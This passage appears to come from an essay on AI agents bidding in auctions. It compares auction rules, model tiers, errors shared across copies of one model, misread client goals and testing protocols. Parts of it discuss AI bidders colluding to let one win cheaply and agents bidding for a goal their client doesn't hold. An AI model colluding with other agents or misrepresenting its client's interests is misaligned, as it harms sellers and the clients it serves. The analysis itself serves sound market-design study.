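Suppose two bidders in the first-price auction use strong models that bid two thirds of their values, and the third uses a cheap model that bids 27.6% more than that. With uniform values, two thirds is still the best bid for the strong models, but a strong bidder with a value of 30 now earns 22% less on average than it would against two equilibrium rivals. The bidder with the cheap model wins 48% of auctions, and in 14% of auctions the item goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

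In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models haggled over consumer goods, and the choice of seller model affected the result more than the choice of buyer model. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling.

Price tiers don't reliably identify which client has the advantage. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Gemini-3-Pro made a profit of $587 selling to Qwen3-Max, while Qwen3-Max made $315 selling to Gemini-3-Pro. This gap between two flagships was slightly larger than the gap in sellers' profits between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

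A second-price auction reduces this inequality if the cheaper model can recognise the dominant strategy. GPT-5 mini bid as accurately as GPT-5 in this type of auction, so a client would gain nothing by paying for the larger model.

### Errors that copies share

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, roughly 40% of the sealed-bid plans were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model with the same value and prompt. Copies of a model are therefore likely to make the same mistakes, so those mistakes may not average out across many participants the way designers often hope.

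If three agents in a second-price auction each bid two thirds of their value 3% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three underbid at once in about one auction in 37,000. If they all run the same model and an unusual description on 3% of listings causes the error, all three underbid in about one auction in 33. When all three underbid, average revenue drops by a third, from $24.50 to $16.33.

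Duplicates also make tests less informative than their size suggests. The main analysis covered 14,073 sealed-bid plans, but only 8,839 remained after the researchers removed the repeats.

### When the agent has the wrong goal

An agent can also bid perfectly for a goal its client doesn't have. Suppose a client values an item at 30, but the agent infers a value of 24 from a vague request and bids 24 in a second-price auction. The agent's loss is zero measured against its own estimate, but about 10% measured against what the client wanted. A simple mechanism can't fix this, because the same agent would drop out of a clock auction at 24.

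Even a reasonable instruction can make agents play worse. Zhu and colleagues told some agents to be averse to risk, for example by paying only $4 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. Truthful reporting is still the best strategy for a risk-averse participant under both of the rules they tested. But the agents bid an average of $4.71 too low, compared with $2.67 without the instruction, and their matching errors rose from 4.2% to about 19%. An instruction to seek risk led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid an average of $8.40 too much. Telling an agent to "be careful" could easily get a client a worse result than giving no such instruction.

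### Choosing between designs

Strategy-proof rules appeal to people who hold the convergence view because they think capable agents make such rules practical in more markets, and to people who hold the uneven-competence view mainly because agents don't have to predict their rivals. Hoshino and colleagues concluded that strategy-proof rules brought results closer to what the designer intended, but agents still misreported under top trading cycles, so strategy-proofness isn't enough by itself. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise found that truthfulness in a strategy-proof sealed-bid auction depended on the model.

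The case for simple interfaces rests mainly on the view that models' competence is uneven. If all models had converged on rational play, these interfaces would be unnecessary, and the 3-cent average error suggests that some strong models no longer need them for a standard second-price auction. A clock auction also adds chances for error. With 50-cent steps, a bidder with a value of $30 has to answer about 60 times, so if each answer has a 0.1% chance of a software or formatting error, about 6% of its auctions will contain one. Adding a sentence that explains why truth-telling is safe is much simpler, but the explanation has to be true of the rule in use. For example, telling students under the Boston mechanism that rejections are harmless would mislead them.

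Someone who holds the exploitation view would put limits on collusion first, and those limits can conflict with the other design choices. Showing when rivals leave a clock auction seems to help people bid truthfully, but it also lets bidders check whether others are keeping to a collusive agreement. Collusion in repeated auctions is harder to sustain when there are more bidders and less information about who broke the agreement, so a platform could run the clock without announcing exits. The models in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues improved without seeing when rivals left.

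Choosing a price rule involves a similar conflict. A second-price auction makes honest bidding easy, but an agreement to let one bidder win cheaply can hold even in a single auction. A first-price auction makes such an agreement harder to keep, because anyone can break it with a slightly higher bid, but it requires agents to predict their rivals' bids. A platform with a few regular bidders has more reason to choose the first-price rule than one with many occasional bidders.

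The uneven-competence and exploitation views are both reasons to test with the models that will take part. A designer who accepts the convergence view might instead test one strong model under one rule and extrapolate. Claude Sonnet 5 would have passed that test with the usual description but failed it with the other description.

A useful test would record the payoff lost at each value, along with the average and worst-case losses. It would repeat the auction with several correct descriptions of the rules, with copies of one model and with mixtures of strong and cheap models. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes serious errors less than 1% of the time, the test needs about 300 independent trials without one. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Repeating the same value and prompt adds little independent evidence. Low losses wouldn't rule out rule-breaking, because exploit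 rates vary widely between equally capable models. The platform would have to repeat the test whenever it rewrites its instructions or a developer updates a model.
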